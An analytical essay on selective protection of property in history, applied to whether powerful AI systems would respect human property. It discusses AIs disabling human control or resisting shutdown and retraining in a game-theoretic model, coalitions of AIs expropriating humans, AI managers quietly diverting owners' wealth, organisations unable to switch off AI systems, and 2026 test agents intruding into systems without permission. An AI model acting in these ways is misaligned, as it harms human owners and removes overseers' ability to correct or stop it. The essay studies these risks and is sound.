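Porfirio Díaz's dictatorship dominated Mexico from 1876 to 1911, and nearly two decades of revolution, civil war, assassinations and coups followed. In *The Politics of Property Rights* (2003), Haber, Razo and Maurer try to explain why the economy kept growing through so much of this. They argue that investors need the government to protect only their own property, whereas economists had usually assumed that people invest only if it protects property in general. A government can therefore sell selective enforcement to a chosen few and leave everyone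 else exposed.

Favored property holders still need a reason to believe the government's promise to protect them, since a government that can protect a bank can also take its money. Díaz made the promise believable by giving a share of the profits to people who could hurt him. *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business* (Wasserman 2005), a review of this research, describes how this worked in banking. Under an act of 1897, the governor of each state could award a single bank charter, which inevitably went to his political allies. If Díaz had seized a bank's money, he would have hurt the friends of a powerful governor, and he needed the governors to keep order.

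The arrangement collapsed in the civil war that began in 1913. The winning side closed two-thirds of the banks and took the gold and silver reserves of several important ones. In the 1920s, Presidents Álvaro Obregón and Plutarco Elías Calles rebuilt something similar with different partners. In manufacturing, the main trade union federation became the enforcer. Tariffs kept factories profitable, and the unions took part of the profit as higher wages and job security. In return, they helped the government rig elections and fight rebels. If the government had plundered the factories, it would have lost the unions' support.

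According to *Industry*, the book's chapter on manufacturing, political turmoil had little effect on the size, ownership or productivity growth of Mexican industry except in 1914–17, when the fighting was worst. Oil companies did better still. Haber and Razo (1998) report in *Political Instability And Economic Performance* that Mexican oil output grew more than fortyfold during the revolution. The oil companies were mostly foreign, could hire private armies, and had home governments that could press Mexico on their behalf.

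Property holders who relied on others for protection kept it only while their protectors were strong. In Mexico, large landowners had paid revolutionary generals to defend their estates. By the presidency of Lázaro Cárdenas (1934–40) the generals were much weaker, and the government redistributed land on a large scale. In a related argument about Mexico after the revolution, Garfias claims in *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development* that rulers who expect to lose power soon do little to strengthen the state, but act to secure their position when their rivals are temporarily weak.

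The claim that instability did little harm is disputed. Wasserman considers the research a major contribution but complains that the book often asserts what leaders or companies knew or intended without quoting a letter or memorandum. Selective protection was also expensive. Maurer himself estimated that the two privileged banks' monopoly cost 1.6 percent of national output in every year of Díaz's rule, a figure Wasserman calls staggering.

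A more direct challenge concerns foreign lenders. Mexico stopped paying interest on its foreign debt in 1914, agreed to resume in 1922, suspended that agreement in 1924, made another in 1925 and stopped paying again in 1928. Haber, Razo and Maurer think default was the government's best choice in 1924, because foreign lenders had few ways to punish it and were very unlikely to lend more anyway. Musacchio and Gómez Galvarriato (2007), in *Public Finance, Foreign Creditors, and the Costs of the Mexican Revolution*, argue instead that Mexico meant to pay but had to spend the money fighting rebellions. In their view, default then shut Mexico out of loans while other large Latin American countries were borrowing heavily in the 1920s, which left it too poor to establish order.

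Whichever side is right about the motive, the default left foreign lenders unwilling to trust Mexico again, while manufacturers inside the country went on investing. Fear spread to the people who most resembled the victims, but hardly at all to owners who had some other reason to feel safe.

The cases differ in whether the expropriation frightened other property holders. James I's default frightened other lenders, and *Kelo* frightened other homeowners. But white farmers had little to fear from Georgia's lottery, and investors in German firms recovered their confidence once the Jewish owners had been forced out. Assadi points out that Cherokee removal reduced trust in the United States, because other tribes found it harder to take its offers seriously and the wars against them became more costly. But those tribes were also outside the favoured group, and white Americans needed their trust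 less each year.

Taking from one group therefore endangers all property only if the other owners can't see why they would be exempt. The taker can reduce their fear by choosing victims they don't identify with, so fear of being next gives little protection to a group that other owners already regard as different, but strong protection to people whose titles and circumstances resemble their own. Owners may also feel safe when they shouldn't. Mexico's bankers had good reason to feel secure under Díaz, but a few years later soldiers took the money from their vaults.

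### Alaska: a claim that blocked a pipeline

Assadi uses Alaska to explain why rich places survive among stronger neighbours. He puts its wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion, and thinks the other states don't take it mainly because doing so would destroy trust in property. But in 1971 Congress extinguished the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples. Trust in American property survived, and the Native peoples received far more than most dispossessed groups.

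Alaska Natives had a weak legal position. The United States bought Alaska from Russia in 1867. An 1884 law barred anyone from disturbing Native people on land they were using, but left their title for Congress to settle later. In *Tee-Hit-Ton* the Supreme Court held that such laws gave them no permanent rights, so Congress could have ended their claims without paying. They numbered only about eighty thousand, according to EBSCO's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act*, and they claimed around 400 million acres, more than the state's whole land area.

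When Alaska became a state, it gained the right to choose about 105 million acres of federal land. Native groups protested, and in 1969 the Interior Department froze the transfers until Congress had dealt with the Native claims (Congressional Research Service, *Alaska Native Lands and the Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act (ANCSA)*, 2021). Meanwhile, companies had found oil at Prudhoe Bay on the Arctic coast and wanted to pipe it to the southern port of Valdez, across land that Native people claimed.

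In April 1970 a federal judge stopped all work on the pipeline until the claims were resolved, according to the National Park Service's *Alaska Subsistence*. Oil companies then joined the campaign for a settlement, and within a week a Senate committee approved a bill offering $1 billion and 40 million acres. The Senate passed it that July, but the House did not act before the session ended. Congress passed a different bill in 1971, and President Nixon signed it on 18 December.

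Native Alaskans had leverage even without winning their claim, because the companies could not build while the title was unsettled. If, to use invented figures, each day's delay cost the companies $1 million and the lawsuits would take three years, they would be better off paying anything up to about $1.1 billion to end the dispute immediately, even if they were certain to win. The companies did not have to pay the $962.5 million settlement themselves. The federal government deposited $462.5 million over eleven years, and the other $500 million came from oil and gas revenue in Alaska.

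The Congressional Research Service puts the land at roughly 45 million acres, received in exchange for claims to more than 360 million. Most accounts give 44 million, and the Bureau of Land Management (2021), which carries out the transfers, gives 45.7 million. The money came to about $12,000 for each Native person, or $3 for every acre they gave up, and the land to about 550 acres each. The government had offered the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache 93 cents an acre in 1892, though prices rose several times over in the next eighty years.

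The settlement gave the land to more than 200 village corporations and 12 regional ones, with Native people as shareholders. The village corporations generally own the surface and the regional corporations the minerals. These are businesses under Alaskan law, and they can sell their land, unlike tribes whose land the federal government holds in trust. The act also ended every reservation in Alaska except one and made no express provision for traditional hunting and fishing rights. Shareholders would have been free to sell their shares to outsiders from 1991, which might have repeated what happened to allotted land, but Congress extended the restrictions in 1987.

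This kind of leverage depends on the taker needing clear title. Georgia could distribute Cherokee farms by lottery while its right to the land was in legal doubt, because the winners trusted the state's militia to keep them there. An oil company about to spend billions on a pipeline needed permits that a single judge could suspend. Māori gained similar leverage over the transfer of Crown land to state companies in 1987. Such leverage can also be used only once. After Native Alaskans exchanged their claims for land and money, they could no longer delay the pipeline, and their security depended on ordinary property law.

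### The owners who keep their property

These eight cases are a poor guide to how often weak owners lose their property, because the table includes only cases in which somebody's rights failed. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable. The standard warning against it is a 1991 article by Barbara Geddes, which Haber and Razo cite in criticizing studies of revolutions. A scholar who looks only at countries that had revolutions may find that all of them had angry peasants, but never learn how many countries without revolutions had them too.

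Suppose, again with invented figures, that there have been 1,000 weak groups of owners and that governments expropriated 20 of them, 18 of which had stopped being useful to the government. That share alone exaggerates how much usefulness explains, because 784 of the 980 groups that kept their property had also stopped being useful. Of the 802 groups that were no longer useful, 18 lost their property, or 2.2 percent, compared with 2 of the 198 useful groups, or 1 percent. Ceasing to be useful would about double a group's risk of expropriation but still leave it small. Nobody has the real figures, so the true risk could be far larger or smaller.

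In ordinary life, most weak owners seem fairly safe. Retired people live on savings and pensions that younger, stronger people could vote to take. Children own houses and bank accounts, and a small shareholder receives the same dividend per share as the billionaire who controls the company. In Assadi's example, a man selling ice cream on a beach is safe from Amazon despite being far less sophisticated.

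In each of these cases, the weaker holders seem to be protected because the same rule protects somebody stronger. A company that refused to pay its small shareholders would have to break a rule its large shareholders also rely on. Pensioners vote, they have children who would otherwise have to support them, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Indian voters, by contrast, could not expect to become maharajas. Amazon and the ice-cream seller both answer to courts and police that neither controls, so we can infer little from the seller's safety about how Amazon would behave if it ran the police.

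Some holders in the usually safe majority have also lost property. Osage children had registered headrights and court-appointed guardians, but some of the guardians robbed them. Governments can erode pensions through inflation without openly taking anything, as happened with the samurai's bonds.

Comparisons within a single case are better evidence than the list of eight. In these, one government dealt with two groups of owners who had similar property but differed in some other way, so the comparison includes owners who kept their property or were paid as well as those who did not. Zimbabwe is the clearest example. Its government seized farms in the same campaign from owners who were covered by foreign investment treaties and owners who were not, but it paid the covered owners a far larger share of their claims in money.

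## Would AI systems seize human property?

Zimbabwe's treaty-protected farmers had the support of foreign governments. In an economy where AI systems did nearly all the work and held most of the power, humans who lived on rent, interest and dividends would have no stronger ally. Their property would be safe only if the AI systems had their own reasons to leave it alone.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that AI systems might seize human property. He compared humans in a robot economy with people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have little work to offer, so they care mostly about whether the inhabitants are law-abiding enough to respect their savings. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could have a long and prosperous future.

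A real retiree abroad also has a passport, a home government and money that local shopkeepers want. India's princes were closer to the position Hanson described. They lived on guaranteed pensions in a country with working courts, and a parliament that no longer needed the princes ended the pensions. But they kept the houses and shares they held under the same law as every other Indian owner, which supports Hanson's point about a shared law.

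### Why AIs might protect human owners

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, makes a fuller argument. He proposes giving AIs with lasting goals the right to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own the same kinds of property as people. He does not think the models available at the start of 2026 qualify. Humans could still own land, shares and the companies that make AIs, but not the AIs themselves.

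Suppose that millions of AIs own property and trade with one another, and that a coalition of them could easily take everything humans own. Assadi thinks the other AIs' fear of being next would deter the coalition. They would have just seen owners lose everything because they were weak, and the coalition would lose more from their reaction than it gained from the seizure. Fear here means only that an AI predicts a loss and acts to avoid it.

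Assadi calls secure property a focal point, a rule that everyone follows because they expect others to, just as British drivers keep to the left. On this view, human owners would be safe even if AIs did not care about them and the owners had nothing to sell. Assadi also denies that respect for property is a human instinct, which AIs might lack. He cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described hunter-gatherer bands that used ridicule, ostracism and sometimes murder to make skilled hunters share their kills. The example supports his claim that incentives sustain property, but it also suggests that a society can keep a rule of taking from its most successful members for a very long time.

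Filan, who interviewed Assadi for his podcast, objects that AIs would have an obvious way to single out humans. If humans produce nothing and even the weakest AIs produce something, AIs could take only from those who produce nothing, and no working AI would need to worry. Assadi replies that newer models will eventually replace any working AI, which will then live on its savings as the humans do. An AI that expects this would not want a rule that allows taking property from those who produce nothing.

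The reply works only for AIs that save. Assadi points out that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips. But if it spent all its wages on paperclips each day, it would have very little to lose when it became obsolete.

Filan then imagines AIs so advanced that nothing will ever replace them. They do 60 percent of the work, weaker AIs do the other 40 percent, and humans do none. Assadi thinks the strongest AIs would still hesitate to rob the humans, because the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages. Filan answers that the strongest could destroy the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi replies that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could leave nothing worth capturing. He adds that an economy will always want small, cheap AIs for simple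 tasks, so the victors would have to build new ones. This also supports Filan's argument, since AIs that can build new workers have less to fear from a strike.

The treatment of animals is a harder test. Following the writer Katja Grace, Assadi argues that humans don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, although they could usefully clean the insides of pipes. AIs and humans can talk, so he expects them to trade. Filan points out that pigs don't want to die, and that people who kill them seldom consider that stronger beings might one day treat humans the same way. Assadi answers that animals don't follow a rule against killing either, and that most people have never thought about future AIs, whereas AIs will certainly know that later AIs are coming. But people who work on the dangers of AI have thought about it a lot. Filan's impression is that they are more often vegetarian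 than the general population, but that most are not. If they are a guide, knowing that one could be treated the same way changes behaviour only a little when the change requires an immediate sacrifice.

### Three rival rules

Assadi accepts that AIs would abandon the existing property system if they would gain more under another rule. He considers three alternatives: a single superintelligent AI owns everything, only beings with superhuman coordination skills have property rights, or all AIs have property rights but humans don't.

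A single dominant AI would have no other agents to frighten, so Assadi's argument would not apply to it. He thinks such an AI is unlikely because it would require a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software faster and faster. The researchers Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If r is 2, doubling the research makes software four times as efficient. The same computers can then run four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each improvement takes longer than the last.

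Assadi gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that progress came with ever more chips and data. During an explosion the number of chips would be fixed and the AIs would have to generate all their own data, which he thinks would slow them down. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10 percent. He also expects AIs to enter the economy gradually because their skills are so uneven. His examples, such as AIs that excelled at programming contests but struggled to book flights, date from the start of 2026 and are already becoming outdated, though the unevenness may last longer.

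A rule that protected only expert coordinators would require AIs that could trust one another almost perfectly. Assadi doubts this, because even rational parties hide their true strength and cannot always bind their future selves. Two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them could hide a back door in it. Filan replies that language gave humans an enormous advantage over animals, and that it would be a strange coincidence if no comparable advance remained. For example, AIs might simulate a partner accurately enough to see whether it would cheat. Assadi thinks others could simulate humans too, perhaps by training a model on a person's data, so this advance might not exclude humans.

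As for a rule that protected AIs but not humans, Assadi argues that few of the possible divisions in a society lead to war, and he expects coalitions to include both humans and AIs. He thinks humans could make a war between the two more likely by denying AIs any rights. In 1804 Jean-Jacques Dessalines, Haiti's first ruler after its slaves won their freedom, ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

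### Gains from trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to own property, but their argument relies on trade between humans and AIs. They begin with a game, with invented payoffs, in which humans and AIs have conflicting goals and AIs have no legal rights. Humans can "attack" by shutting an AI down or retraining it, and AIs can attack by permanently disabling human control.

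| | AIs attack | AIs do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans do not attack | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by also holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to the AIs. Each side therefore attacks and gets 1,000, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

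A treaty between the two sides would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Without enforceable contracts, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5 and leaves the seller with 0, so nobody trades and each side stays at 1. If courts make cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, while an honest trade brings each side 3. After 1,667 honest trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

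Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that even then both sides could attack, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Their result also requires that neither side knows when the trading will end. An AI that expected human work to become worthless after another 1,000 trades could gain only 3,000 more by trading, so it would do better to attack and gain 5,000.

The AI's patience also matters. If it counts later gains for less at a steady rate, even an endless series of trades has a limited total value. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But for the total to exceed 5,000, each trade must count for at least 99.94 percent as much as the one before. An AI that traded once a day would have to value a gain a year away at about 80 percent of the same gain today, which seems plausible.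 If it traded only once a year, it would need almost perfect patience.

Human work must therefore stay valuable for a long time. Salib and Goldstein think it might, even if AIs become better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth $1,000 to an AI, and repairing its machines by robot would use half an hour. The AI saves $200 by hiring a human to do the repair for $300, even if the human takes all day. But this works only if the AI is short of something humans don't need, such as specialised chips. If it were short of energy, which humans need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

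Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails once humans have nothing left to offer, whereas Assadi thinks humans could still live safely off their property. Salib and Goldstein also argue that humans could not credibly promise never to shut AIs down, because the promise would benefit one side only at the other's expense, and humans would be tempted to break it later. By the same reasoning, AIs would have little reason to keep paying rent to people who produced nothing. Assadi would have to answer that AIs that stopped paying would frighten other AIs.

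Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and by 1999 studies linking trade between countries to peace outnumbered those linking it to conflict by about two to one. But this evidence comes from groups of roughly comparable ability, and German Jews' long history of trade with their neighbours did not protect them.

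### Would AIs honour human titles at all?

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the writer Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, discusses inequality among humans after AI has replaced all labour. Several critics objected that it assumed human property would survive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, compared a human's property title to an index card with "I OWN YOU" written in crayon and waved at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, added that property has certainly not been robust to changes of this size in the past.

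Yudkowsky's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a property title has force by itself. It is a weaker answer to Assadi's view that titles would matter only because AIs would gain by honouring them, since the sea has nothing to gain. Habryka's point is better supported, because English lords and Irish Catholics lost most of their land after a change of ruler, which is presumably a smaller upheaval than the arrival of superhuman AI.

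In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected these replies and added his own. He expects that if humans kept great wealth after losing their power, AIs would eventually cooperate to take it while respecting one another's property. He thinks this has often happened to groups that were rich but otherwise powerless. The record of selective enforcement mostly supports him. AIs would not need extraordinary abilities to do this, since each would know whether it belonged to the group being expropriated.

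The outcome depends on how AIs interpret the victims' loss. An AI that saw the victims as owners who had become useless would expect the same to happen to itself one day, while one that saw them simply as humans would not have this worry. Assadi's argument works only if most AIs adopt the first interpretation, although the second is at least as obvious.

AIs might still object to the seizure because they did business with the victims. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which imprisoned merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism and took their assets. Foreign merchants who had lent them money could not collect, so they became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. AIs that had lent to humans or owned companies with them would lose money in the same way. This may protect humans better than AIs' fear of being expropriated next, since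 the loss is certain and immediate. But the AIs could cover the loss by paying the victims' debts out of the seized property, as the Ottoman law of 1915 provided.

### Chain reactions and partial losses

Filan also worries about what happens after one violation. If each of 200 AIs independently has a 0.5 percent chance of deciding to seize human property, the chance that at least one tries is 63 percent. Once one succeeds, the rule against seizure is weaker and the others have less reason to keep it. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" but thinks AIs might police one another. Policing should be easier if the offenders are few and weak. Filan points out that the United States could hardly police Andrew Jackson, because he was its president. Policing would also be much harder if many copies of one model reached the same decision at once.

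Partial taking is a more serious gap in the argument for security. Assadi argues mainly against the idea that AIs would take everything, and he agrees with Filan that taking some of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. A modest levy on one group may not frighten other owners much. If AIs took a tenth of human property every ten years, humans would have about 35 percent left after a century. Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue among states that contain both humans and AIs, and he accepts that some people will lose property in them. He thinks humans who denied AIs all rights might face "some kind of rectification of property" and keep less than they were supposed to have.

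### The historical claims

Assadi uses Cherokee removal as an example of irrational expropriation. He contrasts it with Jefferson's policy of persuading Native peoples to farm and then acquiring the land they no longer needed. In the interview he describes this as a partly forced sale that might have left them about a tenth of their land, and he calls it rational though not just. So even the policy he considers rational would have taken most of what the weaker side owned. This peaceful approach had also stopped working by the 1820s, because the Cherokee had become farmers and refused to sell any more.

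He blames removal partly on the government's inability to keep settlers out, but Jackson had withdrawn the troops sent to do that. Removal damaged other tribes' trust, but nobody has shown that this harm outweighed the value of the cotton land, and Georgia plainly gained.

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of total expropriation that was clearly rational for the taker. He says its people had lost so much technology during some 10,000 years of isolation that they resembled humans from half a million years ago. That comparison is badly exaggerated. The Tasmanians were modern humans who fought the settlers for years and negotiated their own surrender, and Assadi acknowledges that historians dispute whether they had lost the ability to make fire.

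California is another candidate for that description. During the gold rush, federal officials signed eighteen treaties that promised land to Native peoples, and the Senate secretly rejected all of them in 1852. Settlers took nearly all the land, and the Native population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to about 30,000 by 1870. Miners and ranchers wanted the land far more than they wanted Native workers, though some exploited Native labour. Unlike the Tasmanians, these peoples had dealt with Spanish and Mexican governments for decades.

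The Herero of South West Africa, now Namibia, had even closer ties to the people who dispossessed them. They signed a protection treaty with Germany in 1885 and bought goods from German traders on credit. After they rebelled in 1904, German forces killed most of them through battle, thirst and imprisonment in camps. By 1907 the government had confiscated almost all their land and cattle. Settlers then complained that they could not find enough workers. The case supports Assadi's view that extermination is often irrational, but it also shows that this irrationality gives victims little protection.

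### Assadi's conditions and odds

Assadi does not expect his argument to hold in every future. He thinks human property would be safest if there were many kinds of AI with different abilities, and if they became powerful gradually while already sharing a legal system with humans. He also assumes AIs would not hate humans. Filan suggests an AI with random goals would be very unlikely to hate them, but that training AIs to think a lot about humans might make hatred more likely. Assadi finds this plausible but thinks current methods of training AIs to share human values are working.

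Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at about 5–10 percent if AIs receive property rights, and thinks it might be twice as high if they do not. These are rough personal estimates that he does not derive from a model. He gives the same 5–10 percent range for a software intelligence explosion, which he treats as one of the main ways such a catastrophe could happen. These estimates do not cover a future in which humans survive but lose much of their property, as many weak owners in history did.

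### What AIs can own in 2026

Assadi's proposal would require a large change in the law. As Salib and Goldstein explain, an AI has no legal rights or duties. It is property, like other software, and its owner may copy, change, restrict or delete it. It can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner can take whatever it earns. Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

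An AI can nevertheless control property in practice. A person may let it trade from an account or run a company, though the person or company remains the legal owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company whose rules leave every decision to software, and then withdraw as its last member. This idea is largely untested.

Giving AIs the right to keep their wages would also make companies less willing to build them. Filan has suggested that the idea might amount to a hidden proposal to pause AI development. Assadi answers that companies could train AIs to hand over their wages voluntarily, or could keep a share of each AI's earnings. Filan objects that if companies could make AIs that obedient, humans would hardly need AI property rights for protection. Assadi replies that later generations of AIs may drift from the first generation's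 goals.

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage, but not to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their affairs private. They fear that the last three powers would let AIs outgrow the need to trade with humans.

Some pressure for AI ownership may come from people who love their AI companions. Marriage would let a companion inherit without a will and hold property jointly. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong 2026) argues against allowing such marriages, partly because the company that supplies the companion could still change or withdraw it. A fortune left to the companion might in effect belong to that company.

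In 2026, AI agents being tested entered other organisations' systems without permission. These agents owned nothing they could lose, so the intrusions are weak evidence of whether AIs that own property would respect humans' property rights.

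## How human owners could lose out without any seizure

Human owners could keep legal title to their property in an economy run by AI and still get very little from it. Taxes, dishonest managers and new technology have all impoverished owners whose deeds remained valid. These losses would probably alarm other owners less than open seizure, so the fear that Assadi relies on to protect human property would do less to prevent them.

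### A state that no longer needs its citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens largely because they depend on them. Citizens pay taxes, fill the army and police, and staff the offices and courts that apply the law. A government that treats them badly enough loses revenue, or its soldiers refuse orders. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than elections, though elections are the more visible control.

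AI could end all of these forms of dependence at about the same time. Governments could tax AI companies instead of wages, replace soldiers and police with machines, and use software to draft laws and decide cases. A legislature could then change the rules on dividends, inheritance or compensation without worrying about the owners, as India's Parliament did with the princes in 1971. Shareholders would keep their shares but be entitled to less.

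Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, quote a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

**(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))**

Here α is capital owners' share of national income, and ε reflects how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5 and workers earn 60 percent of national income, the government can collect up to 46 percent of national income from them. If workers earn 10 percent, the limit is 9.5 percent, and if they earn 1 percent, it is about 1 percent.

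The government would then have to get most of its revenue from taxing capital. Even if humans owned that capital, the government would not depend on them for this revenue, because it could collect the tax directly from AI companies, which would earn the same profit whoever held their shares.

Governments funded by oil are the closest existing comparison. Kulveit and his co-authors note that such rentier states can ignore most citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues wrongly include Saudi Arabia and Oman, along with Venezuela, among countries where most people live in abject poverty. The Saudi and Omani governments spend much of their oil revenue on public jobs, health care and subsidies. Most Saudis have little political power, but they generally keep their homes and businesses. Rich Saudis have been less secure. In November 2017 the authorities detained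 hundreds of princes and businessmen, and later announced settlements worth more than $100 billion. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens would lose influence than that most of them would lose their property.

Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think ordinary people could keep political power even if nobody needed their work. They argue that power can come from the ability to destroy, which AI might spread widely, for example by helping more people make biological weapons. They hope society can find a safer way to share power, just as people whose jobs no longer keep them fit can go to the gym. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit answers that biological weapons threaten people more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state that feared such weapons would have a reason to want fewer people at liberty. His objection is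 convincing, because the essay does not describe a form of power that millions of people could safely hold.

*Gradual Disempowerment* may overestimate how far the process would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while the government still needed human soldiers, judges and taxpayers, those people would keep some bargaining power.

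### Taxes that outgrow the owner's income

AI companies might also outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. Landowners would gain at first, because the price of land would rise. But a tax based on that price would rise too, while a family living on its own land might earn no more than before.

Suppose a family has an income of $40,000 a year and owns land that could rent for $15,000 a year. AI companies then want the land for solar panels, which raises the possible rent to $200,000 a year. The table assumes that buyers expect to earn 5 percent a year after tax.

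| | Before, taxed at 1% of its price | After, taxed at 1% of its price | After, taxed at 95% of its rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible rent | $15,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Yearly tax | $2,500 | $33,333 | $190,000 |
| Price of the land | $250,000 | $3.33 million | $200,000 |

With the 1 percent tax, the family could hardly afford to stay, but it could sell and become rich. With the heavier tax, it would have to leave with less than the land was worth before the companies arrived. Trammell and Patel note that nobody would want land if the tax exceeded what the land could earn. A human family would become unable to pay at a much lower tax rate, because the tax depends on what the most profitable user could earn there. Native American families lost allotted farms over much smaller tax bills.

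Voters can stop this while they still control the government. In 1978 Californians limited property tax to 1 percent of a property's assessed value and capped most yearly increases in that value at 2 percent until the property is sold. Human landowners would therefore be most at risk if voters had already lost their influence.

The danger may also be distant. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5 percent of the world's income, and note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture. They expect land to become much more valuable if solar panels and robot factories start to fill the world. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a human economy and an AI economy might then come into conflict over energy, land and minerals, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space.

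The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, offers a more hopeful view by applying Olson's theory of the stationary bandit to AI. He argues that even an AI that cared nothing for humans and ruled them without rivals would take only part of their output if it was patient enough to want them to keep producing. If people could move between competing AIs, each would have to take less. And if an AI had no lasting interest in humans, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive until it paid them in advance.

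Thompson's argument requires humans to produce something that the AI wants. A landlord who lives on rent has no output to withhold and cannot take his land to another ruler. The argument might therefore hold for human workers but not for human landlords.

### Managers whom owners cannot check

Owners could also lose control to the AI systems that manage their property, much as Osage families did to their court-appointed guardians, although these owners might choose their managers freely. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to companies that leave more decisions to AI. They also think financial markets might move too fast for people to take part.

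An owner could lose out while keeping every legal power over an AI manager. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how an organisation can keep its legal authority over an AI system, and even physical access to it, but be unable to switch it off because nothing else can do the work. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) notes that public offices may likewise lose the human experts who could have corrected or replaced the system. An investor who dismissed one AI manager would have to hire another whose work he understood no better.

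Small losses could add up over time. Suppose a fund earns 10 percent a year and its manager diverts one percentage point. After fifty years each dollar has become $74 instead of $117, so the owner has lost 37 percent of what he should have had. But he has seen a gain of 9 percent on his statements every year, so he may never suspect anything.

Shareholders already have a milder version of this problem, because managers know far more about the company than they do. People with small stakes in thousands of companies have little reason to examine each one closely. They rely on auditors, regulators and courts, whose staff can usually understand a company's accounts if they make the effort. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends keeping independent backup systems, maintaining human expertise, and rehearsing the switch from one system to another. These precautions would cost money, so companies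 facing competition would be tempted to skip them.

Reliably loyal AI agents would protect owners better. Owners would no longer be at a disadvantage if they could get agents that served only them and were as capable as any others. An aristocrat in the same position in 1800 would have had engineers, inventors and factory managers who worked only to enrich his family. With such agents, human owners might keep roughly the same share of the economy even if they understood little of it.

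This reply depends on a technical problem that researchers have not yet solved, and on whose instructions the agents follow. A billionaire might leave his fortune to a foundation run by AI systems, with orders to advance science and reinvest the proceeds. The systems could obey him perfectly for centuries while no living person received any income from the fortune or had any say over it.

Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts to own a growing share of wealth. American law requires foundations to spend about 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 20 percent a year and spent the required 5 percent would still grow by about 14 percent a year.

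### Wealth in forms that owners do not hold

In his comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit predicts that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero. He cites the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares human owners with the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Before industrialisation, most productive wealth was land. Aristocrats owned much of it and dominated politics. They seemed well placed to finance the new factories, canals and railways, but much of the new wealth went to other people.

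Landowners knew what a field could yield but not which mill or railway would succeed. An industrialist could start with a small loan, reinvest his profits and keep most of the gain. Landowners could charge him rent, but they could not tell how much his factory would earn and had to compete with each other. Millidge expects AI systems to have a similar advantage over human investors.

Investors today can buy a fund that holds shares in every large public company, but new companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Most people can't easily invest in private firms, and 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

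A modest difference in growth rates can shrink the owners' share of wealth. If human wealth grew by 10 percent a year and total wealth by 12 percent, humans would be 117 times richer after fifty years, but their share of the total would have fallen from 100 to 41 percent. The smaller share would hardly matter for most purchases, but it would matter for land and political influence, where each buyer competes with all the others. Kulveit and his co-authors call this relative disempowerment and think that rapid growth could hide it.

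Many aristocratic families did stay rich. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester, and the Grosvenors, whose fields west of London became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among Britain's richest families. But counting the titled families that are rich today leaves out those that sold their estates and are now little known. British peers were also an unusually small and wealthy group. In Spain, Hungary and Poland, nobles made up several percent of the population, and many were already poor.

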